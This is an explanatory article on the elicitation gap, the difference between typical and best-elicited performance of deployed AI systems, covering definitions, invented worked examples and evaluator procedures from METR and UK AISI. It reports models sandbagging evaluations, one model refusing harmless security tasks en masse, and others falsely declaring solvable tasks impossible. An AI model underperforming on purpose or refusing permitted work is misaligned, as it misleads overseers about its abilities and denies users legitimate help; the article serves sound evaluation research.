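# The gap between typical and best-elicited performance of deployed AI systems

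## What a deployed AI system is and why its results vary

The elicitation gap of an AI system is the difference between its usual results and the best results people can get from the same underlying model. Most work on the subject concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and code and increasingly carry out whole tasks. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean changing what surrounds a model (its prompt, its software, the computation it can use) or training it further, to get the best performance it can reach.

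Typical performance is the average result under the setups that real users or standard tests use. Best-elicited performance is the highest score anyone has reached with a stated set of methods and a stated budget. It is always a lower bound on what the system can achieve under those limits, because someone may later do better. The elicitation gap is best-elicited performance minus typical performance on the same tasks. Both figures depend on many parts of the system between the model and the user.

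### The model and the system around it

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of numbers and a procedure for calculating with them. Training sets the numbers, called parameters or weights, and in most products they don't change afterward. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and policy documents to see how people distinguish a model from a system. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, which is the exact layout of the calculation. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in input and delivers output, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts.

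The distinction between model and system is fairly clear for most parts of a chatbot. The weights belong to the model. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation, belongs to the system, as does any collection of documents the chatbot can search. Filters that screen requests for dangerous content are harder to place, since some of them are trained models themselves. The distinction can matter in court. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese AlienChat case, in which the court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them, and not the underlying model, because parts of the application outside the model had brought out the behaviour.

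A deployed system is a model as people receive it, with its instructions, settings, tools, filters and limits, and a company can build several from one model. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when those safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. So if a security engineer asks Fable for a working attack on her own test server and gets a disappointing reply from Opus 4.8, she learns about the deployed system and Opus 4.8 but not about what the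 model behind Fable can do.

Such blocks are rare for most people. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said they occurred in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the filters would sometimes block harmless requests. Early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than version 5.1.

### Tokens, prompts, scaffolds and benchmarks

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model then calculates how likely each token on the list is to come next. Software adds one of the likely tokens to the end of the text, and the model repeats the calculation. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 of these passes, as Anthropic explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026). Running a trained model this way is called inference, and the computation it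 requires is called inference compute. More tokens require more compute and cost more. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes.

A prompt is the model's entire input, and the line the user types may be the smallest part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, combines the user's message with the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, notes about the project, the conversation so far and any files already loaded, and sends them as one request. The model works only from this request and what training left in its weights. If a programming library came out after training ended, the user can paste its manual into the prompt, and the model will use it for that request only, because the weights don't change.

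Deployed systems also limit how much a model can read and write. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 can read up to 1 million tokens and write up to 128,000. A response that reaches a hard output limit is cut off.

Anthropic says the effort setting controls how many tokens Claude spends on a response. In a programming task, it affects how many files the model opens, whether it runs the tests, and how much it does before returning to the user. The chat application's menu has five levels, from low to max, and Anthropic marks one as the default for each model. Defaults also differ between companies. A table of reasoning settings from the software company Docker lists the default as medium for OpenAI's models and off for Anthropic's, while for Google's Gemini 3 it varies by model. Anthropic advises people to keep the default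 for most tasks, and most people probably do. If so, the choice of default strongly affects typical performance.

By itself, a model only produces text. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns this text into action by giving the model tools, managing its memory and running it in a loop. An agent is a model running in such a loop. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the scaffold assembles the model's input at each step, carries out the model's tool calls, checks the output, and determines when to retry and when to stop. They stress that the model keeps no memory between steps beyond what the scaffold puts back in its input. If the scaffold shortens the record of a long job and drops an important error message, the model loses that information too, however capable it is.

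Fine-tuning is training on more examples after the main training, usually to suit a model to a particular kind of work. Unlike everything else described so far, it changes the model's parameters.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, gives an agent real problem reports from popular software projects and grades its repairs by running each project's tests. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. An agent's score on such a benchmark is a single number that measures the scaffold and the model together.

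### Five things that move the result

| What varies | Examples | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Wording of the request, background the user pastes in, the system prompt | The user and the product's developer |
| Scaffold | Access to files or the web, a way to run tests, rules for retrying | The product's developer |
| Compute | Effort level, token budget, number of attempts | The product's default, or whoever pays |
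| Further training | Fine-tuning on a company's own past work | The model's developer, or a customer with the means |
| User | Skill at stating a problem, noticing a wrong answer, asking again | The person, and the employer who trains them |

Evaluators work mostly with the first four rows. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, using scaffolds, and generating several answers and keeping the best. It also mentions setups where several copies of a model criticise each other's work.

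The rows overlap. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on a set of game-like puzzles and had it report any difficulty it met before carrying on. This nominally changed only the scaffold, not the model or the effort setting. But the runs used more tokens than the plain agent in every comparison, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. The paper could not determine how much, because an agent that does better also gets further into the game and uses more tokens on the way. The user row overlaps with nearly all the others, since users write prompts, pick products and sometimes change the effort level. Apart from these, the last row mostly covers the user's judgement.

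Chance adds variation beyond these five sources. The same system can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so Anthropic recommends several trials per task.

### One bug in three setups

This example, including its numbers, is invented. A tool-hire shop in New York uses a small program to bill customers for late returns. Customers who return a drill on the evening it is due sometimes pay for an extra day because the program records return times in universal time, which is four or five hours ahead of New York. It therefore records a return at nine o'clock on Tuesday evening as Wednesday.

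The owner opens an ordinary chatbot on its default settings, pastes in the function that counts the late days, and asks why it charges too much. The function is correct, and the fault is in a file she has not pasted. The model guesses that the count is off by one and subtracts a day. The evening customers stop complaining, but customers who really are late are now charged for one day too few.

The same model now runs inside an agent that can open every file in the project and run its tests, with a budget of one million tokens. It finds that the program records returns in universal time and writes a test for a nine o'clock return, which fails as it should. It then changes the function to convert the time to New York time before counting. The new test passes, but two old ones break because the monthly invoice code passes the function a date without a time. The program treats that date as midnight,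 and the conversion moves it to the previous day. The agent runs out of tokens partway through changing the invoice code. Under SWE-bench's rule this attempt scores zero, as the chatbot's would, although the agent had found the cause and written most of a repair.

With a cap of ten million tokens, the same agent succeeds. It reads the invoice code, undoes its first repair, and changes the code that handles returns at the counter so that it converts the time before passing it to the function. All the tests pass. The agent tries one more case, a return on the night the clocks change, finds nothing wrong, and stops after using three million tokens. A cap of three million would have been enough, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

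The prompt and the user affect the result even in the cheapest setup. If the owner had mentioned that the program stores times in universal time, the chatbot would quite likely have found the fault in one reply of a few hundred tokens. A programmer might have thought to mention it, or would at least have distrusted a repair that subtracts a day without explaining where the extra day came from. A model that the shop's software supplier had fine-tuned on its own past repairs might have raised universal time as a possible cause without a hint.

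### Who wants the typical result and who wants the best

Suppose a firm has 200 bugs of this sort. The chatbot fixes 30% of them, an agent with one million tokens fixes 55%, and an agent with ten million fixes 70%. Staff send 90% of their requests to the chatbot and the rest to the one-million-token agent. Typical performance is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 55, or 32.5%. Best-elicited performance is 70% if nobody has tried anything better, so the elicitation gap is 37.5 percentage points.

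A buyer or employer estimating how much work the tool will save people should plan on about 32.5%. Reaching 70% requires paying for the larger agent and getting staff to use it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues more generally that a model with a strong leaderboard result may still fail once a company has surrounded it with its own data, filters and workflows. The institute, Singapore's government body for AI safety testing, therefore tells evaluators to access a system the way its users do, with the same tools and filters in place. It also wants them to consider response time and cost per successful task, which a leaderboard score leaves out.

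Safety evaluators have the opposite worry, that they will underestimate a system. If the task is breaking into a computer network, the average user's results matter much less than what a skilled and well-funded attacker could achieve. UK AISI names underestimation as the error to avoid, and points out that attackers differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and the computing power they can pay for. This makes "best" a little harder to define, because a lone amateur and a state agency could get different results from the same system.

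Forecasters also look to best-elicited results, but for a different reason. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that as token prices fall, budgets that were once prohibitive become affordable. Today's best-elicited result may therefore be a rough guide to what ordinary users will get later, though not a guarantee. Typical results would stay where they are if nobody improved the software and staff kept using only the chatbot.

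A single figure in the middle would mislead all of them. If the firm's software supplier advertised 50%, that figure would overstate the staff's results by more than half and fall 20 points short of what a determined user can get. Zhang and colleagues see the same problem in published benchmark scores, which readers take to describe the model, the whole field's progress, or the agent they might deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined, because the score came from one model inside one particular scaffold.

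*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running a model in several scaffolds when judging the model, and counting the scaffold as part of what is tested when judging a deployed system. The invented firm with 200 bugs would therefore report 30% as the chatbot's result, and report the 70% together with its scaffold and ten-million-token budget.

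## What counts as a model's best performance

The invented firm got its 70% with a particular scaffold and token budget, and a definition of best performance needs to account for both. Common definitions of what AI can do leave them out. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. That is clear enough for ordinary discussion, but it doesn't specify how hard people must try before they conclude that a system can't do something.

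### The definition

Take a model and a fixed set of tasks. A method, written e, is one complete way of running the model on those tasks: the prompt, the scaffold, the settings, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing a final answer. S(e) is the method's expected score, meaning the average it would reach over many repeated runs. c(e) is its cost per task. E is the set of methods that the evaluator permits, and b is the budget. Best-elicited performance is then

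Best(E, b) = the highest S(e) among all methods e in E with c(e) ≤ b

For typical performance, let w(e) be the share of real use that goes through setup e. Then

Typical = the sum of w(e) × S(e) over all the setups people use

Gap(E, b) = Best(E, b) − Typical

Suppose a law office uses one model to answer questions about its contracts. All the figures here are invented.

| Method | Cost per question | Expected score | Share of real use |
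|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question to a chatbot | $0.02 | 40% | 80% |
| Question with three worked examples in the prompt | $0.05 | 52% | 15% |
| Agent that can search the office's files | $0.40 | 66% | 5% |
| Same agent run five times, with a vote on the answer | $2.00 | 71% | 0% |

Typical performance is 0.80 × 40 + 0.15 × 52 + 0.05 × 66, or 43.1%. The best performance is 52% with a budget of ten cents a question, 66% with a dollar, and 71% with five dollars, so the gaps are 8.9, 22.9, and 27.9 points. If the office also permits fine-tuning, and a tuned agent scores 74% at 60 cents a question, the gap with a one-dollar budget becomes 30.9 points.

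The model and the staff's habits stayed the same, but changing E and b more than tripled the gap, so the gap has no definite size unless E and b are stated. It can even be negative. With a budget of two cents, the best result is 40%, which is below the typical result because a fifth of the office's questions already go through more expensive methods. To rule out a negative gap, E and b have to cover every setup in use.

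A model's best performance can't fall when E or b grows, since the old methods are still available. It can stay the same, as it would if the office raised its budget from 50 cents to a dollar without permitting fine-tuning.

An evaluator never tries everything in E, which may contain millions of prompts, so the best measured performance is only a lower bound on Best(E, b). *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) pictures observed ability as a region inside the model's full ability, which elicitation enlarges. Different prompts, fine-tuning procedures and adjustments to a model's internal workings can reveal different parts of what the model can do.

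Luck can make a model's measured best performance higher than its true best. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts on 100 tasks, and each prompt would solve half the tasks in the long run, the highest-scoring prompt will typically score about 59% by chance. Evaluators usually correct for this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

The budget also needs a unit. In the table, b covers only the cost of running a method, but finding the method can cost far more. An engineer might spend six weeks on a prompt that adds three cents to the cost of each question. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists much of what an evaluator would need to record: the model's version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, how the evaluator gains access to it, its settings and tools, and its inference budget in tokens or queries.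 The evaluator should also record the effort that went into finding the method.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach one?

Fine-tuning fits the definition as one more method that an evaluator may include in E, but it is harder to say whether the original model already had the ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin treat the tuned model as a second model. They see no difference in kind between tuning an existing model and starting a new training run from its weights. But they accept tuning as indirect evidence about the original. If a model learns to do a task with very little computation compared with its original training, it probably had the ability already. They suggest that the computation needed could measure how hard an ability is to draw out.

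The amount of computation used in tuning is only a rough guide to whether a model gained new knowledge, because the content of the training examples matters too. For example, a model might score 20% on a chemistry test because the marking program can't parse its rambling answers. A researcher tunes it on fifty geography questions with one-word answers, and its chemistry score rises to 60%. The examples contained no chemistry, so the model must already have had that knowledge. She then tunes it on 5,000 solved chemistry problems, and it reaches 75%. The last 15 points could come from new knowledge or from better use of old knowledge. Testing the model on kinds of problem that her examples left out would help separate the two, but not completely, since practice on one kind of problem may also improve performance on others.

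An evaluator can report a model's best performance with and without tuning, and describe the training data and budget. A later section covers experiments that test the question directly, using models whose hidden abilities the researchers already know.

For some purposes, it makes no difference whether performance after tuning counts as the model's best. A criminal who has a copy of the weights and can afford the tuning gets the better performance either way. The distinction matters much more to someone predicting what the untuned model will do.

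### When a person helps

An agent setting up a web server stops at a page that requires a code sent to a phone. A person types in the code, and the agent finishes the job. It seems fair to count this as a success, because the person didn't help with the server itself. On another run, the agent is stuck on an error message for an hour until the person tells it which configuration file to open. Here the person has done part of the task, possibly the hardest part. The next section describes evaluators' rules for separating spurious failures from real ones, but some cases remain borderline even with these rules.

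Under the definition, a helper is part of the method, so her time counts toward the resources the method uses. If b counts only tokens, it doesn't limit her help, and the best score with an expert helper will be at least as high as what the expert could score alone.

The score also stops measuring the model alone when people use the model during the test. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what a user can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create it on its own. The same problem affects human uplift tests, in which a group of people attempts something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system, with an AI system's help. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the outcome depends on the people even more than on the AI. Sorting participants by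 skill doesn't solve this, since the team's size, motivation and knowledge of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) also affect the result. The paper asks evaluators to state which subject they are measuring, which could be anything from the bare weights to the model together with its users. It compares this to testing a fragile glass in a protective box, where an evaluator has to know whether she is testing the glass alone or the glass and box together.

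An evaluator can help a model without changing the task, by reading the result differently. Psychologists use false-belief tests to check whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. A base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may fail such a test because it can't answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model may still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Whether that success counts depends on E. A researcher with access to the probabilities can use them, but a chat user usually can't see them.

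### A right answer that nobody can pick out

Counting only the best of many attempts can also overstate the performance a user would get. If a model answers a certain kind of question correctly one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, twenty attempts will include at least one right answer about 88% of the time. An evaluator with the answer key could report 88%, but a user without it who chose one of the twenty at random would be right only 10% of the time.

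Philosophers have long distinguished producing a result from being able to produce it on request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives two of Anthony Kenny's examples. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Anyone can draw a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but nobody can draw a red one on request. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. It has some chance of writing any text, so if one success were enough to establish an ability, the model would have nearly every ability.

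The definition handles this by making the choice of answer part of the method. A selection rule is allowed if it uses only information that a user would have. The law office's vote is allowed because it needs only the five answers. Users can also select a program by running the candidates against a set of tests, and an attacker can select an attack on a computer by seeing which one works. Selecting the correct diagnosis from twenty possibilities is generally not allowed unless a doctor can check them, in which case the cost of the checks counts toward b.

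The user with twenty diagnoses "can" still give the right one in a sense. *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* (2024) distinguishes an effective sense of "can" from a transparent one. A rescuer who doesn't know which action would save some trapped miners can save them in the effective sense, because one of the actions open to her would in fact save them. She can't in the transparent sense, because saving them as such isn't one of her options. The 88% is a score in the effective sense and is of little use for planning work, but it does show how much a good checker could help, because no way of choosing among those twenty answers could score higher.

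### Two purposes of elicitation

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on the performance a model might achieve in a given deployment. A measured best is also a lower bound, but on something different. If testers reach 71% with five dollars a task, then 71% is a lower bound on the best anyone could achieve with that budget. It is also an upper bound on what a particular thief will achieve, provided the thief has less money than the testers and no better methods.

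Redwood Research divides elicitation by its purpose. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a hostile person could get out of a model by interacting with it or modifying it, for instance by building a scaffold or fine-tuning it. A team of testers tries to do at least as well as the attackers would. In the notation above, the testers' E and b should cover any method and budget that the attackers are likely to have. Judging whether the bound holds then mostly means comparing the testers' skill and labour with the attackers'.

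Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns what the model itself might do. Inputs it receives during deployment could bring out dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing, without anyone trying to cause it. The model might also have sandbagged in the test. The developer therefore builds a substitute model meant to behave at least as dangerously as the real one might, and measures that. The techniques (prompting, scaffolds, fine-tuning) are largely the same for both purposes, but a strong team of human testers doesn't by itself rule out sandbagging, because a model could deliberately underperform for a skilled team as well as for an unskilled one.

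Either bound can go out of date as methods improve. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can rerun its tests from time to time. Redwood Research doubts that a developer that lets anyone download the weights could assemble testers who match the whole machine-learning research community.

### Would the model succeed if it tried?

A best score describes a model's results, but the philosophers Harding and Sharadin ask what it takes for a model to have an ability. They start from an idea that they suggest most researchers in the field use, which is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions. The conditions include the prompt, the procedure for choosing tokens and everything else outside the weights. This is close to best-elicited performance as defined above, but with no limit on methods or budget and with a pass mark instead of a score.

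Harding and Sharadin think reliable success isn't enough to show that a model has a capability, because the success can be a coincidence. Their example is Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has seen all of these vases before and remembers the labels. For models, they cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. BERT relied heavily on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a published set of cause-and-effect questions. Evaluators can't tell from a best score whether a model succeeded in one of these ways. Trying more prompts may make this problem worse, because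 it raises the chance of finding one that triggers a memorised answer.

So Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to. "Trying" here means that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task, and it doesn't imply a will. An evaluator can check for this by changing the input. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question without altering the numbers should not. A model that says 57 only because the prompt told it to give that answer to every question will fail the first check.

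To apply the account, an evaluator runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and calculates the success rate for the rest. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmless chemistry requests and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly. Its ordinary score is 36%, but it succeeds on 90% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin use the same reasoning to explain how safety training can make a model far less likely to write hate speech while leaving it able to do so. Similarly, a perfect output filter leaves the model with the ability, but the deployed system lacks it. Harding and Sharadin also argue for comparing models under whatever conditions suit each one best, even if the prompts differ, as long as each model is really attempting the task.

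Excluding non-attempts could overstate a model's ability, since the 40 requests that the chemistry model answered might have been the easiest ones. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and advise caution about claims of ability when a model attempts only a narrow range of tasks.

### Objections to the account

The most damaging objection to defining ability as success when one tries predates language models. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, perhaps because they remind him of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to. Harding and Sharadin themselves raise a matching case for models. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever make a model try to produce hate speech. Most people would say that the training had removed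 the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

One proposed fix is to require that the model can reach the result through some action practically available to it, which for a text model means one it has a reasonable probability of performing. This handles a model that always refuses, but real models fall somewhere between always refusing and sometimes refusing, so the definition needs a threshold for how likely an attempt must be. Best-elicited performance needs no such threshold, because a method that never gets the model to attempt the task scores zero. But it can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that refuses under every method tried.

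In a second classic example, a good golfer misses an easy putt. She surely has the ability to make it, but she tried and failed, so it isn't true that she would have succeeded if she had tried. Harding and Sharadin's word "reliably" handles this case, since one miss barely lowers a high success rate. But *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* contends that using success rates doesn't fix conditional accounts in general. In its miners case, two people have the same options and the same ignorance, yet the conditional account counts only one of them as able to save the miners. Similarly, if two models know nothing about a set of yes-or-no questions and most of the correct answers happen to be yes, the account could count only the model that always answers yes as able to answer them. Harding and Sharadin's check would probably expose that model, because its answer wouldn't change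 when the question did.

The check has two acknowledged limits. In translation, any change to the input may be relevant to the task, so there is no harmless rewording to try. Also, two abilities that produce identical behaviour in all conditions will pass or fail together, even if the model arrives at its answers differently, and telling them apart would require looking inside the model.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) disputes the account's assumption that models have an underlying competence separate from their performance. People struggle with sentences that have clauses nested inside clauses, and the usual explanation is that they know the grammar but run short of working memory. The paper argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current language models handle such sentences. That may be right about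 grammar, but Harding and Sharadin need only the weaker claim that the same weights can fail under one prompt and succeed under another. The evidence for this is strong, and models that write out their reasoning before answering now have something like extra time.

Voudouris and colleagues reject both average and extreme scores as measures of ability. They treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which engineers measure by finding the force at which the glass breaks. Similarly, to measure a model's mathematical ability, an evaluator would hold the model fixed, make the problems harder along a scale chosen in advance, such as the number of reasoning steps, and record how the chance of success changes. A score of 62.5% on a set of contest problems is very little evidence of how the model would do on problems unlike those. Voudouris and colleagues make a related criticism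 of red-teaming and uplift studies, where testers look for the worst a system will do, because these tests sample only a tiny region of possible situations, limited to those the testers think of.

The objection counts against any single figure, including the law office's 71%. But an evaluator can measure the best performance at each level of difficulty and plot it beside the typical performance. If the two curves are close for short contracts and far apart for long ones, the extra spending helps mainly on the long ones. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a good theory of what makes a problem hard for a language model, so for now the evaluator's scale of difficulty would be partly guesswork.

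## How evaluators search for a model's best performance

Evaluators look for the best method in E by trial and error. They give the model a sensible setup, watch it fail on some practice tasks, work out why, change the setup and try again. When they run out of ideas or money, they run the final setup once on tasks they set aside earlier, and report that score. During the search, they must decide which failures to fix and how much of any increase in score is luck.

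### METR's procedure

In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published detailed guidelines for this search, mainly for agents. They are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without having to do all of that work first. The evaluator needs a development set of tasks to practise on and a test set kept out of that practice.

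An evaluator begins with a basic setup that includes at least some fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools, plus a scaffold that lets the model reason in writing, run commands and read their output, and manage tasks too long for its input limit. If she has several versions of the model or scaffold, she should use the best-performing one. The model should also follow instructions and use its tools about as reliably as models of the previous generation. If it does noticeably worse, the setup is probably at fault.

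She then runs the agent on the development set and reads the transcripts, which record what the model wrote, the tools it called and the replies it got. She works out why each failed run went wrong and sorts the failures into three groups.

| Failure | What marks it | Example | On the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix exists that would work for nearly any task | A bug in the agent's code cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it |
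| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but could do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it after a reasonable attempt on the development set |

Bugs always count as spurious failures. A bad habit counts only if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it. Repeatedly stopping halfway and suggesting that someone else finish the task counts, because a little training will probably fix it. If a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take, that doesn't count, because no single instruction corrects both errors.

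Some tradeoffs look like bugs. For example, if a browsing tool garbles one website, an evaluator could write special code for that site, but this would improve the agent's performance on the practice tasks and hardly anywhere else. METR therefore doesn't let evaluators treat such a problem as an ordinary bug.

The evaluator fixes every spurious failure and then works through the other causes of failure, starting with the most important. She can stop once she has dealt with all the major ones, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. Then she runs the agent on the test set. She may still fix spurious failures here by repairing the fault and rerunning the task, patching it and letting the agent continue, or counting the run as a success.

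These choices can change the score substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent solves 22 of 50 held-out tasks, or 44%. The evaluator finds from the transcripts that 6 of the 28 failures are spurious, 9 are tradeoffs and 13 are real. She fixes the six spurious ones and reruns those tasks. The agent solves four of them, which raises the score to 52%. If she had counted all six as successes, the score would be 56%. If she had also decided during development to count the tradeoffs as successes, it would be 74%.

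One setup reached 44% across all the tasks, but the 74% is a guess at what a better setup might reach, so it could be higher than the model's best performance. METR accepts this risk because it is trying to avoid underestimating a dangerous model. Its guidelines forbid adjustments that lower the score, and count a noticeable drop in the total after runs are excluded or rerun as evidence that someone is gaming the test.

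The guidelines also list warning signs in the results. The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. A low score on easy tasks suggests a poor setup, and successes on very hard ones suggest that a lucky guess can pass. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 in repeated runs of the same task may be crashing in some runs or reading the instructions in two different ways. Evaluators also look for signs that the model memorised a solution during training.

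At the end, the evaluator explains in writing why each imperfect run fell short and states that she knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat her score. It isn't clear how well this works in practice. When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three groups behave as it expects. It called its recommendations "reasoned guesses".

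### Faults that a pass rate hides

The UK AI Security Institute later examined how often such faults occurred in its own tests. It analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which two unnamed developers had released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model made ten attempts, of up to 2.5 million tokens each, at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises where the agent has to find a hidden string of text. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

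One model, labelled B4, didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typed a refusal into the tool for submitting answers, the tool marked it wrong, and the model submitted another, often until the transcript reached about 800 messages. B4 called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Pass rates alone would have made it look like a weaker model.

The effect of the refusals depends on how they were spread across tasks. A task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so random refusals would hardly matter. At a refusal rate of 30%, the chance of refusing all ten times is about six in a million. But B4's refusals seem to have clustered on particular tasks. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, it hardly used its programming tools. The institute estimated that B4 hadn't attempted about a third of the tasks, and concluded that it couldn't comment on whether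 B4 could solve them.

Three other models failed less visibly. After some initial work, they declared the task impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions, even though there was no user. Such messages made up 20% to 60% of their output on ten unsolved tasks. Two models from the other developer barely used their reasoning mode, even though the evaluators had set it to high. The newest models produced few of these less visible failures, but 31% of one model's transcripts contained a warning that the task violated its developer's usage policy.

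Most of these are spurious failures by METR's standard, and an evaluator following its guidelines would have had to fix them before reporting a score. The UK AI Security Institute found the faults but didn't rerun the tasks without them, so the study doesn't show how many more the models would have solved. It also checked only a sample of the results from its automatic searches. Still, having another language model search 90 transcripts for one type of statement cost only about £30.

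### Recording the search

Under UK AISI's 2025 protocol, written for the institute's own teams, researchers treat each change to the setup as an experiment so they can tell whether it helped. They first measure a plain setup as a baseline and choose the type of analysis. They run a small pilot study before the full one and keep test material from leaking into the data they tune on. They also fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help.

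The protocol partly overlaps with the 2024 guidelines, but it also requires reporting changes that didn't work. The institute wants to keep colleagues from repeating them. The record also helps readers interpret the final score, because a top score after three attempts is much stronger evidence than the same score after three hundred.

### Why the best of many setups looks too good

The previous section's twenty equally good prompts, each with a long-run success rate of 50%, produced a top score of about 59% on 100 tasks. The same happens with any kind of setup, because each one's score behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. It averages 50, with a standard deviation of

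√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks

The chance that a particular setup solves 59 or more is only about 4.4%. But the evaluator has 20 setups, and the chance that at least one of them gets there is

1 − (1 − 0.044)^20 ≈ 60%

If she repeated the exercise many times, the top score would average 59.3%. Reporting the top score as the model's ability would overstate that ability by about nine points, even if she ran every test correctly.

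The excess grows with the number of setups and shrinks with the number of tasks. The figures below give the average top score when every setup's true rate is 50%.

| Setups tried | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 2,500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| 20 | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 58% | 53% |

A thousand setups isn't far-fetched, since evaluators can have a language model write and test new prompts automatically.

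This arithmetic assumes that each setup's luck is independent of the others'. In practice, all the setups tend to fail the same hard tasks, so their scores rise and fall together and the excess is smaller. The excess also shrinks if one setup is much better than the rest, because that setup will usually score highest regardless of luck. An outsider who sees only the top score can't tell which of these situations produced it.

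Held-out tasks correct the error. If the evaluator runs the winning setup on 100 new tasks, its luck on the old ones doesn't carry over, and its expected score is 50%. The score from a single run will still vary, falling between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The correction works only if she runs one setup on the new tasks. If she runs the top five and reports the best score, the expected result rises to 56%.

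Ten governments and institutions, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, have agreed on advice about elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document, published in July 2026, describes tuning on the same data used for the reported results as among the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last part while tuning.

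Splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 100 tasks leaves perhaps 25 for the final score, and at a true rate of 50% the standard deviation of that score is ten percentage points. The evaluator therefore exchanges a predictable error of up to nine points for an unpredictable one of about ten. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks matters more, which seems right, since tuning doesn't need 3,500 tasks out of 5,000. Better statistics can help a little. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reports that a method it tried on 22 models often measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques.

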